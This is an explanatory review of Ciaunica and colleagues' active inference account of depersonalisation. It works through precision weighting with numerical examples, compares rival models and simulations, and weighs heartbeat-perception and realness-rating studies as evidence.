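# Anna Ciaunica's active inference account of depersonalisation and the loss of bodily self

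## Depersonalisation and the idea of a predicted self

Depersonalisation is an experience in which people feel detached from their self, body, thoughts or feelings while still knowing what is real. It often occurs briefly, during stress or exhaustion. In a small minority of people it lasts for years, and psychiatrists then diagnose a disorder. In *I overthink—Therefore I am not*, Ciaunica, Seth and colleagues (2022) trace the disorder to how the brain keeps track of its body. They use active inference, a theory in which the brain predicts its sensory input and reduces its errors by revising its beliefs or by acting. In this theory, the brain also predicts the self.

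One person they quote says of an episode, "I'm watching myself doing things, but I'm not present for it," and adds, "I 'know' I'm in control, but I'm not 'feeling' in control." Jane Charlton, who has been diagnosed with depersonalisation, describes in *When the Window Cracks* (Ciaunica, Charlton and Farmer, 2020) a day in March 2002 when she smoked cannabis for the second time in her life and felt her perception draw back inside her head: "my body was still in the world, my mind was only an observer." She hoped the feeling would pass overnight, but she was still struggling with it eighteen years later.

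Derealisation is the corresponding detachment from one's surroundings, which may seem foggy, flat or artificial, as though behind glass. It usually occurs together with depersonalisation. In *Feeling Unreal*, Simeon, Knutelska and colleagues (2003) interviewed 117 patients with depersonalisation disorder and scored each symptom from 1 (none) to 4 (severe). Depersonalisation averaged 4.0 and derealisation 3.4.

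Unlike people with psychotic delusions, people with depersonalisation still know what is real. Someone with a delusion of control is convinced that another agent is moving their arm. A depersonalised person may feel like a robot and still say, as one patient did, "it is mine, it is me, it just doesn't feel like it." In *Depersonalization/Derealization Disorder*, an entry in a manual for clinicians, Spiegel (2025) uses this intact knowledge to distinguish the disorder from psychotic disorders. People with psychosis can also feel depersonalised. In *The Prevalence of Depersonalization-Derealization Disorder*, Yang, Millman and colleagues (2022) cite a Spanish sample in which 24 of 147 patients with schizophrenia or a related disorder scored above a questionnaire's threshold for clinically significant depersonalisation.

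### How common it is and how researchers measure it

Between 25 and 75% of people have had at least one passing episode of depersonalisation or derealisation, according to Spiegel, but only about 1 to 2% ever meet the criteria for the disorder. Its current name in the American diagnostic manual DSM-5-TR is depersonalization/derealization disorder, but much of the research, including the 2022 paper, uses the older name "depersonalisation disorder". To be diagnosed, a person must have persistent or recurrent episodes, know that the experiences are not real, and have symptoms that cause significant distress or interfere with work or social life. The clinician must also rule out other explanations, such as seizures, drug use or panic disorder.

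Yang and colleagues reviewed 23 studies of how common the disorder is. In five of the nine that covered the general population, the rate was between 0.76 and 1.9%. Rates were higher among young people, with 11.9% of 3,809 German pupils aged 12 to 18 and 11% of 198 American psychology undergraduates passing the threshold. Age probably accounts for much of the gap. The German pupils answered the same two-item questionnaire, with the same threshold, as 13,182 German adults aged 35 to 74, and only 0.76% of the adults passed it. Questionnaires cannot rule out other causes as an interview can, but that limitation applied to both German groups.

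Patients' accounts of their condition are consistent with this. In the group that Simeon and colleagues interviewed, the mean age at onset was 15.9 years, and only about 5% of cases began after 25. Half of the patients remembered a sudden start, within hours or days. While 49% could name no immediate trigger, 25% named severe stress, 13% marijuana and 12% panic attacks. Six patients said that dwelling on themselves or their symptoms made things worse, and fourteen said that absorbing tasks brought relief.

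The condition had been continuous since it began for 56% of these patients, whereas Spiegel describes the symptoms as usually episodic. Recruitment may explain the difference. Nearly three-quarters of the patients had answered research advertisements, and the patients had been ill for almost sixteen years on average.

In many experiments on depersonalisation, researchers sort volunteers without a diagnosis by their scores on the Cambridge Depersonalisation Scale. The scale lists 29 unusual experiences, such as the feeling that parts of one's body are not one's own. Respondents rate how often they had each experience in the past six months, from 0 to 4, and how long it lasted, from 1 to 6. Each item is worth up to ten points, so totals run from 0 to 290. The usual threshold for clinically significant depersonalisation is 70.

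Factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which answers rise and fall together, sorts most of the items into four groups: anomalous body experience, emotional numbing, anomalous subjective recall (personal memories that feel as if one had not been involved in them) and alienation from surroundings (derealisation). *Latent profile analysis and principal axis factoring of the DSM-5 dissociative subtype* (2015) notes that other analyses have found two groups or five. In *Zoomed out*, a study of digital media use during the COVID-19 lockdown, Ciaunica, McEllin and colleagues (2022) found the four so closely correlated that they used only the total score. Their participants averaged 49.3 points, with a standard deviation of 35.9. A score of 70 in that sample is less than one standard deviation above the mean, so volunteers in a "high" group need not be ill.

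### Prediction, error and precision

Ciaunica is a philosopher who worked at the University of Lisbon and University College London when the 2022 paper appeared. In 2020 she, Charlton and Harry Farmer had argued that depersonalisation disturbs a sense of self that normally goes unnoticed, but they did not identify the mechanism. For the later paper she joined Anil Seth, Jakub Limanowski, Casper Hesp and Karl Friston, who work on predictive theories of the brain, and looked for the mechanism in those theories.

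The idea behind these theories goes back to the nineteenth-century physicist Hermann von Helmholtz. The brain holds a model of the world and uses it to predict the signals that the senses will deliver. The prediction error is the difference between the predicted input and the input received. The model has many levels. Higher levels send predictions down, lower levels send errors up, and the higher levels adjust until little error remains. In active inference, the brain can also remove an error by changing the input. Someone who expects the warmth of a cup and feels nothing can drop the belief that the cup is in their hand, or close their fingers round it.

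Such a model has to include the body, because sensory input depends on where the body is and what it is doing. Limanowski and Blankenburg (2013), in *Minimal self-models and the free energy principle*, treat the basic experience of being a self as the product of this self-model, the brain's running estimate of the body and agent that it belongs to. The rubber hand illusion shows how easily this estimate can be wrong. An experimenter hides a participant's hand, puts a rubber hand in view and strokes both at the same time. Participants typically come to feel the touch on the rubber hand. They also judge their own hand to be several centimetres closer to the rubber one than it is, at a point between where they see the rubber hand and where they would otherwise feel their own.

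Where an estimate settles depends on precision, the reliability that the brain assigns to a signal or belief. Formally, precision is the inverse of variance: the more widely a signal scatters, the lower its precision. Ciaunica and colleagues give the rule for combining a belief with evidence in words. If both have bell-shaped (normal) distributions, it comes to this:

**posterior mean = (prior precision × prior mean + sensory precision × sensory mean) / (prior precision + sensory precision)**

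The prior is the belief before the evidence arrives, and the posterior is the belief afterwards. Suppose the brain estimates that a hand is 10 cm from the edge of a table, with a standard deviation of 2 cm, and a glance indicates 16 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The precisions, which are the inverses of the variances, are 0.25 and 1, so the posterior estimate is 14.8 cm. In dim light, the glance might have a standard deviation of 4 cm. Its precision would then be 0.0625, and the estimate would move only to 11.2 cm. The prediction error is 6 cm in both cases, but the belief shifts by 80% of that distance in good light and 20% in dim light.

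The same error can thus overturn a belief or leave it almost untouched, depending on its precision, which is why precision has become so important in predictive theories of mental illness. Shaw, Sumner and Berndt (2026), in *Predictive coding and neurocomputational psychiatry*, distinguish precision from confidence in the everyday sense, which is a judgement people make about their own decisions. Precision is a weight inside the model, and a person need not notice it. The brain has to estimate this weight and can get it wrong, so a person may reason well and still reach a false conclusion, just as someone who trusts a broken thermometer may wear the wrong coat.

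### Attention and attenuation

Active inference treats attention as an increase in the precision, or weight, given to sensory signals. Someone listening for a step on the stairs gives more weight to faint sounds from that direction, so a small prediction error there can change what they believe. The brain would do this by increasing the gain of the neurons that carry those errors.

Sensory attenuation is the opposite adjustment, in which the brain gives less weight to sensations that one's own body or actions produce. For example, people cannot tickle themselves. Kilteni (2025), in *The extraordinary enigma of ordinary tickle behavior*, gives the usual explanation, that the brain predicts the touch its own movement will cause and suppresses it. The prediction may draw on a copy of the motor command, which exists only for one's own movements. Knoetsch and Zimmermann (2021), in *The spatial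 specificity of sensory attenuation for self-touch*, point out that another person's touch still tickles when one sees it coming, so predictability alone is not enough to suppress the sensation.

It is still unclear how the suppression works. In *The human tickle response and mechanisms of self-tickle suppression* (2022), people touched themselves while someone else tickled them. The tickling felt weaker and they took longer to laugh or cry out, although they could not have predicted the other person's touch exactly from their own movements. This looks more like a general damping of touch than the cancelling of one predicted sensation. Lowered precision could produce such damping because it weakens a whole sensory channel at once.

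Active inference also needs attenuation to explain how a movement starts. To lift an arm, the brain first predicts the sensations of an arm in motion. The arm is still at rest, so the incoming signals contradict the prediction. If those signals kept their full weight, the rule above would return the estimate to "my arm is not moving", and the arm would not move. A brief drop in sensory precision keeps the estimate close to the prediction, and reflexes then move the arm until the sensations match the prediction.

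Attenuating bodily signals also frees attention for the outside world, and this benefit matters most for depersonalisation. Ciaunica and colleagues give the example of someone picking a ripe cherry. The person feels the cherry keenly and hardly notices the reaching arm, even though the brain is still using signals from the arm and the reach would fail without them. The central claim of the 2022 paper is that this attenuation fails in depersonalisation.

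### The self in the background

Philosophers in the phenomenological tradition, which studies experience as people live it, reached a similar view without neuroscience. When a woman looking at a tree thinks "I am looking at a tree", she makes herself an object of thought, which is reflective self-consciousness. Before she had that thought, she already experienced the seeing as her own, without having to work out whose it was. This tacit sense that an experience is one's own is called the pre-reflective self, or minimal self.

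The same contrast applies to the body. The woman can inspect her hand in a mirror as an object with a certain shape and colour, but when she reaches for a branch, she simply uses her hand. Ciaunica, Charlton and Farmer follow the phenomenologists in holding that every experience includes a pre-reflective self, a philosophical thesis that no experiment has established. The active inference account includes this thesis and the further proposal that the pre-reflective self corresponds to the self-model operating in the background.

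A self-model is transparent when a person experiences through it without noticing it, and opaque when the person attends to it. Both of Ciaunica's papers explain this by comparing the self-model to a window. A landscape seen through clean glass seems directly present and within reach because the viewer doesn't notice the glass. If the glass cracks, the viewer discovers that it was there all along, and the crack obstructs the view. Patients with depersonalisation often use the same image unprompted, describing a pane of glass or a veil between themselves and the world.

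Opacity is not a fault in itself, since people make parts of the self opaque whenever they examine a mood or learn a new dance step. Ciaunica and colleagues think that reflective and narrative forms of selfhood may depend on being able to do this. Ordinarily, once the dance step becomes automatic, people stop thinking about their feet.

Limanowski and Friston (2018), in *'Seeing the Dark'*, relate transparency to the mathematics of active inference. They propose that introspective attention, like any other attention, assigns precision, and that this can make perceptual evidence opaque, so that we notice the evidence itself and not only what it represents. Beliefs about what one is doing at the moment are an exception, because on their view these have to be transparent. This makes it harder to explain how depersonalisation could make the self opaque at its most basic level.

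## How failed sensory attenuation could lead to overthinking and detachment

Ciaunica and colleagues trace depersonalisation to events that make life hard to predict. They propose that such events stop the brain from attenuating the body's signals, so the person feels a loss of control and starts watching themselves to regain it. This watching then keeps the detachment going. Overthinking comes fairly late in the sequence, although the paper's title, a play on Descartes's "I think, therefore I am", could suggest that it comes first.

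### From upheaval to unattenuated signals

The triggering events can be very different. One person might move to an unfamiliar culture and have to keep revising what they expect of the world and of themselves. Another might work under constant pressure, lose their partner in a car crash, or take a drug at a party and panic at how much their perception has changed. The uncertainty may be short and intense or long and steady, but in every case the person feels less in control of their body and actions.

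On this account, the brain tracks the body in order to keep it alive, so it pays more attention to the body's signals when the body seems to be in danger. A person opening a bottle of champagne for the first time watches their own hands closely so that the cork doesn't hurt anyone. This attention is useful, and it ends when the bottle is open. But if the brain treated every action as new and possibly dangerous, it would keep giving full weight to signals that it normally attenuates, and the body could never stay in the background.

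This account explains a passing episode more easily than a disorder that lasts for years. Ciaunica and colleagues regard extra attention to the self as a good response to a threat as long as it is temporary, but they do not explain why it persists in only a few of the many people who go through an upheaval. Also, almost half of the patients Simeon and colleagues interviewed could not name an immediate trigger, though some may have lived with the kind of slow, diffuse stress that people don't think of as a trigger.

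### How a person's own movement becomes evidence against control

To start a movement, the brain has to give less weight to the sensory evidence that the limb is at rest. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the brain holds the belief "my arm moves at 10 cm/s" with a precision of 4, while the senses report a speed of 0. If the brain attenuates sensory precision to 1, the estimate is (4 × 10 + 1 × 0) / (4 + 1) = 8 cm/s. The estimate stays close to the belief, and reflexes can make the belief true. If attenuation fails and sensory precision is 16, the estimate is (4 × 10 + 16 × 0) / (4 + 16) = 2 cm/s, and the brain nearly concludes that the arm is still.

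Ciaunica and colleagues argue that such errors also affect the sense of agency. People normally infer that they are the ones acting partly because the brain has attenuated evidence that they are not. Limanowski, Adams and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Many Roles of Precision in Action* that a faint sensation from a moving limb can be a cue that the movement is voluntary, whereas a strong one suggests that someone or something else caused it. A person whose own movements produce strong sensations may therefore come to feel that they are not in control.

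If the brain estimates the arm's speed at 2 cm/s, as calculated above, the arm should hardly move. But people with depersonalisation move normally, which is a difficulty for the account. Brown, Adams and colleagues (2013), in *Active inference, sensory attenuation and illusions*, simulated this with a person pressing a finger against their other hand. The pressure on the skin could come from the person's own push or from an outside force, while signals from the muscles could come only from their own push. One setting controlled how far sensory precision fell during the movement. The simulated person pressed normally when it was set to 6 but barely moved when it was set to 2.

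Brown and colleagues then kept attenuation low and made the higher-level beliefs about 55 times more precise. The movement came back, but with a false belief that something pushed the hand against the finger whenever the finger pressed on the hand. In the invented example, raising the precision of the belief from 4 to 64 brings the estimate back to 8 cm/s, even with a sensory precision of 16. But the brain now has a very reliable prediction and very reliable evidence against it, so it infers an opposing force, which would explain both.

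This simulation modelled schizophrenia. When healthy people try to reproduce a force by pressing on themselves, they press too hard because their own push feels weaker than it is. People with schizophrenia are more accurate, and the altered settings also reproduced this result. But depersonalisation resembles neither outcome of the simulation, since patients can move and do not believe in an outside force. Immobility, at least, is not inevitable. When Limanowski and colleagues later raised sensory precision in a simulated arm that pointed at targets, the arm still moved fairly normally, although its tendon reflexes became greatly exaggerated.

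*Modelling sensory attenuation as Bayesian causal inference across two datasets* (Eckert, Fuehrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a model in which the brain attenuates a sensation because it has inferred that the sensation has an internal cause. If that is right, weak attenuation in depersonalisation might be a result of feeling out of control rather than a cause of it. Ciaunica and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship is complex, and they cite evidence that attenuation may require a sense of agency.

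### Overthinking as a response

A person who feels out of control will naturally try to regain control, and Ciaunica and colleagues think overthinking begins with this attempt. Patients repeatedly check their inner states, asking themselves "How do I feel now?" or "Who am I?" But the feeling of control depends on leaving the self in the background, so searching harder for that feeling weakens it.

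In active inference, attending to a signal means raising its precision, so someone who monitors their movements to make sure they are in control gives more weight to the very sensations that made them doubt it. Brown and colleagues similarly link this kind of attention to "choking", in which athletes under pressure fail at well-practised movements. They also cite an experiment in which healthy people performed a well-learned sequence of key presses worse when they had to pay attention to it. These findings support the claim that self-monitoring disrupts skilled action, but they don't show that it causes detachment, since an athlete who misses a shot usually still feels that they were the one who took it.

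The 2022 paper conflates the extra weight that the brain gives to bodily signals with deliberate self-examination. The extra weight counts as attention in the theory even if the person is unaware of it. Ciaunica and colleagues describe "over-attending" to the self-model as a side effect of faulty precision, but also as an attempt to regain control. Both could be true, since the automatic change could start the process and deliberate checking could keep it going.

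As the checking continues, the self becomes an object to inspect and control, like the cherry a hand reaches for. The account uses this to explain the split between an "I" that observes and a "me" that acts. One patient says of looking at things that "it feels like my consciousness is somewhere else." In *Whatever Next and Close to My Self*, Ciaunica, Roepstorff and colleagues (2021) give a more everyday example of something turning opaque. People forget the clothes they are wearing until the fabric itches, and then can hardly think of anything else.

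Limanowski and Friston make an exception for beliefs about one's current actions. This exception fits patients who know they are the ones acting but find their sensations strange. The 2022 paper claims that the pre-reflective self also turns opaque, which would require that self to include more than beliefs about current actions.

In the last step of the account, the person withdraws. Attention to the self leaves less for other people and the surroundings, and Ciaunica and colleagues hold that the sense of self depends on exchange with both. With less of that exchange, people ruminate more and feel cut off from themselves as well as from the world. One patient quoted in the 2021 paper seeks physical contact during deep episodes because only constant exchange with other people keeps them connected to the world. Ciaunica, Roepstorff and colleagues conclude that people must be able to forget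 themselves to feel close to themselves. They expect touch to ease detachment and looking in a mirror to worsen it.

### Two models of the self

The account also has to explain how someone can feel out of control while knowing that they are in control. Ciaunica and colleagues suggest that the brain maintains two models of the self that explain the evidence equally well. Both represent the person as an embodied perceiver, but only one represents them as in control of their own perception. The models are incompatible, and if the brain cannot settle on one, the person is uncertain about what sort of self they are.

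Ciaunica and colleagues think this uncertainty may explain why depersonalisation is so distressing. If so, people with more severe depersonalisation might be more anxious, but the two studies they discuss had conflicting results. Sierra and colleagues (2012) examined 291 patients and found a weak link between anxiety and depersonalisation, but only in those with milder depersonalisation. Millman and colleagues (2021) sorted patients into five groups by symptoms and found similar anxiety in four of them and the highest level in the most severe group.

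In psychosis, a person may explain strange sensations by concluding that someone else is in control. According to the 2022 paper, people with depersonalisation avoid this conclusion by lowering their confidence in their own expectations. If a key no longer turns in a lock, someone who is certain it is the right key may decide that somebody has changed the lock, but someone who doubts their memory can suppose that they picked up the wrong key. In the same way, a person who suspects that their expectations are wrong can feel strange sensations without blaming them on another agent, and can go on believing that they are in control even though it doesn't feel like it.

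This fits part of the simulation by Brown and colleagues, in which the false belief arose only when predictions and sensations were both very precise. But the simulated person also needed precise predictions to move. If depersonalised people lowered their confidence in those predictions, they should become less able to move. The account can avoid this result if confidence falls only at a higher level, in expectations about how acting should feel, while the predictions that drive the muscles stay strong. Ciaunica and colleagues hint at this when they call the lowered confidence "a form of metacognition", or thinking about one's own thinking. They do not explain why people with psychosis fail to make the same adjustment.

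### Inconsistencies in the account

The 2022 paper is also inconsistent about which signals receive too much weight. Ciaunica and colleagues first speculate that the core mechanism is "imbalanced precision weighting towards self-priors", meaning too much trust in existing beliefs about the self. They later describe depersonalisation as tilted towards "bottom-up modes", in which incoming signals dominate. These are opposite errors under the weighting rule. Too much trust in existing beliefs is also hard to reconcile with the lowered confidence that is supposed to preserve insight.

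The statements could be compatible if they apply to different levels of the brain's model. A person might give too much weight to sensations from their limbs and cling to a general belief that they are in danger, whatever the evidence. The paper allows for imbalances at various levels, but it does not specify which imbalance occurs at which level in depersonalisation. Until someone does, evidence of overly strong beliefs or of overly strong sensations could support the theory, which makes it hard to test.

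One of the account's main predictions has a similar problem. If attenuation fails, sensations that people cause themselves should produce larger responses than usual, closer to the responses produced by other people's touch. Ciaunica and colleagues predict a failure of attenuation but describe it as a "reduced" response to stimuli caused by oneself and by others. A general reduction would suggest too much attenuation. They may have meant that the difference between the two responses is smaller, but they did not write that. In *It Is Movement All the Way Down*, Alekseeva and Ciaunica (2025) make the prediction that the theory requires, which is that in depersonalisation, signals from the self should be "amplified rather than attenuated".

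A simulation would have forced the authors to choose between these options, but the 2022 paper presents a diagram and leaves the mathematics to future work. Sensations are at the bottom, models of the self, other people and the inanimate world are in the middle, and a top level sets the precisions and selects the combination of models that best explains the sensations. Brown and colleagues had to give each precision a value in their simulation, which is how they discovered that failed attenuation alone would stop movement.

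Failed attenuation is not specific to depersonalisation. Researchers have found weakened attenuation in schizophrenia, Parkinson's disease and functional neurological disorders, in which people have symptoms such as paralysis without neurological damage. It may also occur without any illness. Alekseeva and Ciaunica cite a study of experienced meditators by Poublan-Couzardot and colleagues (2025), in which those with higher mindfulness scores attenuated their own touch less, although an intensive retreat did not significantly change their attenuation. Something else must determine whether weak attenuation leads to detachment, a delusion, a movement problem or no problem at all. The most likely candidates in the 2022 account are two later steps, the lowered confidence and the anxious monitoring, so much of its explanation depends on them.

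### Heartbeat, breathing and walking

The 2022 paper deals mostly with deliberate actions such as reaching and running. Alekseeva and Ciaunica extend the theory to movements that never stop. They distinguish bodily movements, such as the heartbeat and breathing, which continue without intention, from bodily actions, such as walking to a shop. Heartbeat, breathing and walking are rhythmic and therefore easy to predict, so the brain can normally attenuate the signals they produce. Signals from the hands are much less regular because they depend on what the hands are doing. Alekseeva and Ciaunica propose that the steady rhythms provide a stable background for the sense of self.

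Alekseeva and Ciaunica also argue that these rhythms have to fit together. During exercise, the heart rate can synchronise with a person's stride, as researchers have observed in long-distance runners and in people going about their daily activities. One hypothesis is that this coupling eases the heart's work by sending the peak of blood pressure to the muscles as they relax. Alekseeva and Ciaunica think the coupling also matters to experience because it connects signals from inside the body to actions in the world.

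They suggest that in depersonalisation the brain gives these rhythms too much precision, which makes them seem irregular. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the brain expects a heartbeat every 1,000 milliseconds, with a standard deviation of 50. A beat that comes 30 milliseconds late is not unusual. If the brain expects a standard deviation of only 5, the same beat is six standard deviations late and produces a large error. The brain may then keep revising its predictions to follow small variations it should ignore. If the same thing happens with footsteps, the two rhythms no longer line up, and the body stops feeling like a single whole.

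Alekseeva and Ciaunica predict that the heart and the stride will synchronise in most people but not in people with depersonalisation. Their argument for this is about how the brain perceives these rhythms, and a brain that misjudges the timing of heartbeats and steps could perceive them as unconnected even if they were perfectly synchronised. Misperception could affect the rhythms themselves because, according to active inference, the brain's predictions also guide the reflexes that regulate the internal organs. The paper is theoretical and does not test whether such an effect is strong enough to disturb the synchronisation.

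The account's other predictions are easier to check. People with depersonalisation should have more trouble coordinating breath and movement in yoga, and their symptoms should ease after a run that requires such coordination. Alekseeva and Ciaunica add that any training should work implicitly, without asking people to concentrate on their bodies, because concentrating could strengthen the signals they need to forget. Even if exercise did help, that alone would not confirm the theory, since a run also distracts people from rumination.

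Alekseeva and Ciaunica say they do not yet know which fault comes first. The brain may fail to turn down the errors from the body's own signals, or it may turn them up. Either would leave the signals too strong. Comparing movement with rest might distinguish the two, since a failure to turn signals down should matter most while people are moving, whereas a general increase should also affect sensations they did not cause. Poor prediction is another possibility, because a brain that predicts the body's movements badly will produce large errors even if it weights them correctly. Limanowski and colleagues note that few studies of self-produced sensations test for both weak attenuation and poor prediction. Researchers have found evidence of both in people with schizotypy, a set of traits that resemble mild symptoms of schizophrenia.

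## Whether bodily signals are too strong or too weak, and what overthinking does

Ciaunica and colleagues think the brain gives too much precision to signals from the body, including the internal organs. Yet many patients describe a body that feels numb or absent, and according to several rival theories these signals are too weak. The theories also differ on whether overthinking causes detachment or follows from it.

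### Imprecise predictions and muted emotion

Anil Seth, a co-author of the 2022 paper, proposed a model with Keisuke Suzuki and Hugo Critchley in 2011. *The Interaction between Interoceptive and Action States* describes the model as having an agency component, which controls movement, and a presence component, which regulates the internal organs. Each component sends out a control signal and a prediction of the resulting feedback, then compares the prediction with the actual feedback.

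In *Examining the association between depersonalisation traits and the bodily self*, Gwyther, Lenggenhager and colleagues (2024) describe a model in which depersonalisation is a disorder of presence that results from imprecise interoceptive predictions, meaning predictions of signals from inside the body. This is fairly close to the 2022 account, because under the weighting rule an estimate depends on the ratio of the two precisions. Halving the precision of a prediction therefore shifts the estimate exactly as far as doubling the precision of the incoming signal. However, imprecise predictions leave the brain less sure of its estimate, while precise signals make it surer.

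But Ciaunica and colleagues describe the earlier model as one in which imprecise interoceptive signals fail to update higher-level beliefs. If the incoming signals are imprecise, the estimate stays close to the prediction, which is the opposite error. "Imprecise interoception" can therefore mean that the body has too much influence on the self-model or too little. *Past and Future Explanations for Depersonalization and Derealization Disorder*, a review by Gatus and colleagues, combines the two ideas by proposing that trauma makes interoceptive predictions imprecise and that the brain then relies more on its other senses.

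Philip Gerrans instead regards impaired processing of self-related feelings as the core of the condition. Emotional numbing is common, but feelings may not all fade together. In the lockdown survey *Zoomed out*, people with higher depersonalisation scores said that their positive emotions had become less vivid since the pandemic began and their negative emotions more vivid.

### A simulated agent that silences its heartbeat

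Mauricio Sierra and Anthony David proposed that in depersonalisation the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps to control emotion and action, inhibits the insula, a region that receives information about the state of the body. In *Depersonalization disorder as a systematic downregulation of interoceptive signals* (2022), Saini, Ponzo and colleagues, including David, simulated how this inhibition might develop.

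Saini and colleagues simulate an agent with interoceptive channels, which carry information about its body, and exteroceptive channels, which carry information about the world. The agent combines them to infer an overall state, such as "safe" or "in danger", and it prefers to be safe. The researchers feed it contradictory observations, in which its body is highly aroused, indicating danger, but its surroundings are calm. They give the example of a person whose heart races at the sight of a rabbit.

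An agent can usually resolve such a conflict by acting, but here there is nothing to fight or run away from. Dissociation is the only policy that has any effect. It increases the variance the agent assigns to its interoceptive channels, which lowers their precision. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the agent expects a heart rate of 70 beats per minute (standard deviation 10) and senses 130 (standard deviation 5). The weighting rule gives an estimate of 118. If dissociation multiplies the sensory variance by 100, the estimate falls to about 72, although the heart is still beating at 130.

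The agent does not dissociate whenever its heart speeds up, because a noisy channel is a poor explanation of ordinary sensations. For a single channel, and leaving out a term for the agent's uncertainty about its estimate, the equations imply that dissociation wins when:

**(error² / variance) × (1 − 1/θ) > ln θ + 2h**

The error is the gap between the sensed and the inferred heart rate, θ is the factor by which dissociation multiplies the variance, and h is how strongly habit favours not dissociating. If θ is 100 and h is 2, the error must exceed about 3 standard deviations to trigger dissociation. Each episode strengthens the habit of dissociating, which lowers h. The threshold falls to 2.2 standard deviations when h reaches 0, and to 0.8 when h reaches −2.

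Saini and colleagues ran the simulation for the agent's first fifty episodes. Whenever the heart rate rose past a threshold, the rate the agent inferred dropped to a normal level, and the switch was almost all or nothing. As episodes accumulated, a lower heart rate could trigger the next one, and each lasted longer. They conclude that a single episode could lead to a chronic disorder in this way.

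Saini and colleagues partly built the silencing into their simulation. They made dissociation the only effective policy, gave the agent certain knowledge of what each policy does, and left out the option of seeking help. They did not model where the arousal comes from. The simulation therefore shows that silencing the body is a reasonable solution for an agent with no alternative, but not that people use it. The growing habit is more interesting because it follows from repetition, but it fits only some patients. More than half of the patients Simeon and colleagues interviewed had been depersonalised continuously from the start, without a build-up of separate episodes.

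The simulation is also in tension with the evidence that Saini and colleagues cite for it. In the model, dissociation changes how the brain processes the heartbeat and leaves the heart racing. But they count patients' reduced autonomic activity (weaker automatic bodily responses, such as sweating) as support for their view.

The model offers an explanation of why patients know that their detachment is not real. Saini and colleagues locate the silencing in the anterior insula, which they link to an emotionally coloured sense of the body as part of one's history. The posterior insula, which tracks the body from moment to moment, still works normally. A person would then still register the body as theirs, but it would not feel like part of the self they have always been.

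Saini and colleagues consider their model compatible with the overthinking account. They suggest that people who cannot explain their arousal may try to "think away" what they feel, in which case the overthinking would follow the bodily conflict. The two accounts may well describe different stages, but they still differ on the precision given to the heartbeat during an episode, which is unusually high in one and unusually low in the other.

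### What heartbeat tasks have found

Ciaunica and colleagues predict that people with depersonalisation are unusually good at sensing their heartbeat, as they should be if their interoceptive signals are too strong. Patients should instead be unusually bad at it if the brain suppresses these signals before they reach awareness. Michal, Reuchlein and colleagues (2014) expected patients to perform poorly, but reported normal accuracy in *Striking Discrepancy of Anomalous Body Experiences with Normal Interoceptive Accuracy*.

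Twenty-four patients and 26 healthy volunteers did two tasks. In the first, they silently counted their heartbeats over seven intervals of 20 to 75 seconds, without taking their pulse. Patients scored 0.69 on average and volunteers 0.71, where 1 is a perfect count. In the second, they heard tones that followed each heartbeat by either 230 or 530 milliseconds and judged whether the tones were in time with their heart. Patients did slightly worse, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The severity of depersonalisation was not significantly related to performance on either task.

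After the tasks, the patients averaged 1,056 on a scale of current symptoms from 0 to 2,200, compared with 35 for the volunteers. So they felt detached from their bodies at about the time they were counting their heartbeats normally. This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which the body is cut off from conscious experience during an episode.

However, the study was small. Given the spread of scores, the result is compatible with a true difference of about 0.1 in either direction on the counting task, which is more than half a standard deviation. It is also unclear what the tasks measure. People who did well on one did not reliably do well on the other, so the two are unlikely to measure a single ability to sense the heart.

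Sedeño, Couto and colleagues (2014), in *How Do You Feel when You Can't Feel Your Body?*, found impaired heartbeat perception in one patient, a 23-year-old man whom they compared with five healthy controls, also men. When asked to tap a key in time with his heartbeat, he did worse than the controls in three of the four rounds without a cue. He tapped as accurately as they did when he could hear a recorded heartbeat or his own heart through headphones, so poor motor control does not explain the result. He also had two anxiety disorders, and a single case cannot show what is typical of depersonalisation. His results are more useful as a challenge to theories centred on emotion, because he reported severe bodily detachment but his emotional numbing score did not differ significantly from the controls'.

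A person's performance on these tasks depends on attention and guesswork as well as on the signal. Heartbeat-evoked potentials, the brain's electrical responses to each heartbeat, avoid this problem because nobody has to report anything. Schulz and colleagues studied these responses in patients in 2015, and Saini and colleagues cite altered cortical processing of the heartbeat as evidence that patients have difficulty processing signals from the body. But an altered response could fit either theory. To decide between them, researchers would need to know whether the alteration reflects a change in precision, and in which direction.

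Gwyther and colleagues asked 514 adults without a diagnosis how much they notice their bodily sensations and how much they trust them. Depersonalisation scores were unrelated to noticing (a correlation of −0.08) but strongly related to lower trust (−0.52). Trust is a conscious judgement, unlike precision, so low trust can't be equated with low precision. The trust questions also overlap with the depersonalisation questions. The trust scale includes "I am at home in my body", and someone who often feels outside their body will naturally disagree, whatever the cause.

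In the 2022 account, strong bodily signals would make heartbeat perception more accurate, but Ciaunica and colleagues also write that constant mental scrutiny makes people worse at "listening" to their bodies. Without an estimate of the size of each effect, the account is compatible with good, normal and poor heartbeat perception.

### Judging how real a picture looks

In *Lifting the veil*, Kusztor, Mulay and colleagues (2025) tested whether derealisation changes the link between how vivid something looks and how real it seems. The study was a registered report, meaning the journal accepted the plan before they collected the data.

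In the first experiment, 200 people saw photographs of flowers, rooms, landscapes and people, and rated how real each looked compared with what they see in daily life. Half saw pictures with altered colour saturation and half with altered contrast, at five levels from very low to very high. In the second experiment, 125 others moved a slider until each picture matched their everyday experience. All of them then rated their current symptoms of depersonalisation and derealisation.

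Symptoms made no detectable difference to the settings that people chose. The ratings were about 1,359 times more probable under a model without symptoms than under one with them when saturation varied, and 131 times more probable when contrast varied. The results did not show the hypersensitivity that Kusztor and colleagues had set out in advance as one possibility, in which people with more symptoms would judge only the altered pictures as less real.

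The ratings are compatible with a small general effect of symptoms. People with more symptoms tended to rate all the pictures as slightly less real, whatever their saturation or contrast. The model with symptoms also allowed for changes in how people responded to each level of vividness, and the lack of any such change counted against the whole model. The result is therefore stronger evidence that the link between vividness and realness is intact than that symptoms have no effect on realness.

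Kusztor and colleagues favour the view that derealisation lies in how people interpret their experience, not in what they see. But judging a picture on a screen may differ from judging the room one is sitting in, and they suggest using virtual reality to alter a person's whole surroundings. Only about 15% of their volunteers scored at the level of patients, and most had mild symptoms or none. The experiments do not test whether signals from the body are too strong, because photographs of flowers and landscapes are not self-related.

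### How to test attenuation directly

Heartbeat tasks do not test the 2022 paper's central claim that attenuation fails, either. Ciaunica and colleagues presented this failure in depersonalisation as a prediction and called the specific mechanism "an open question".

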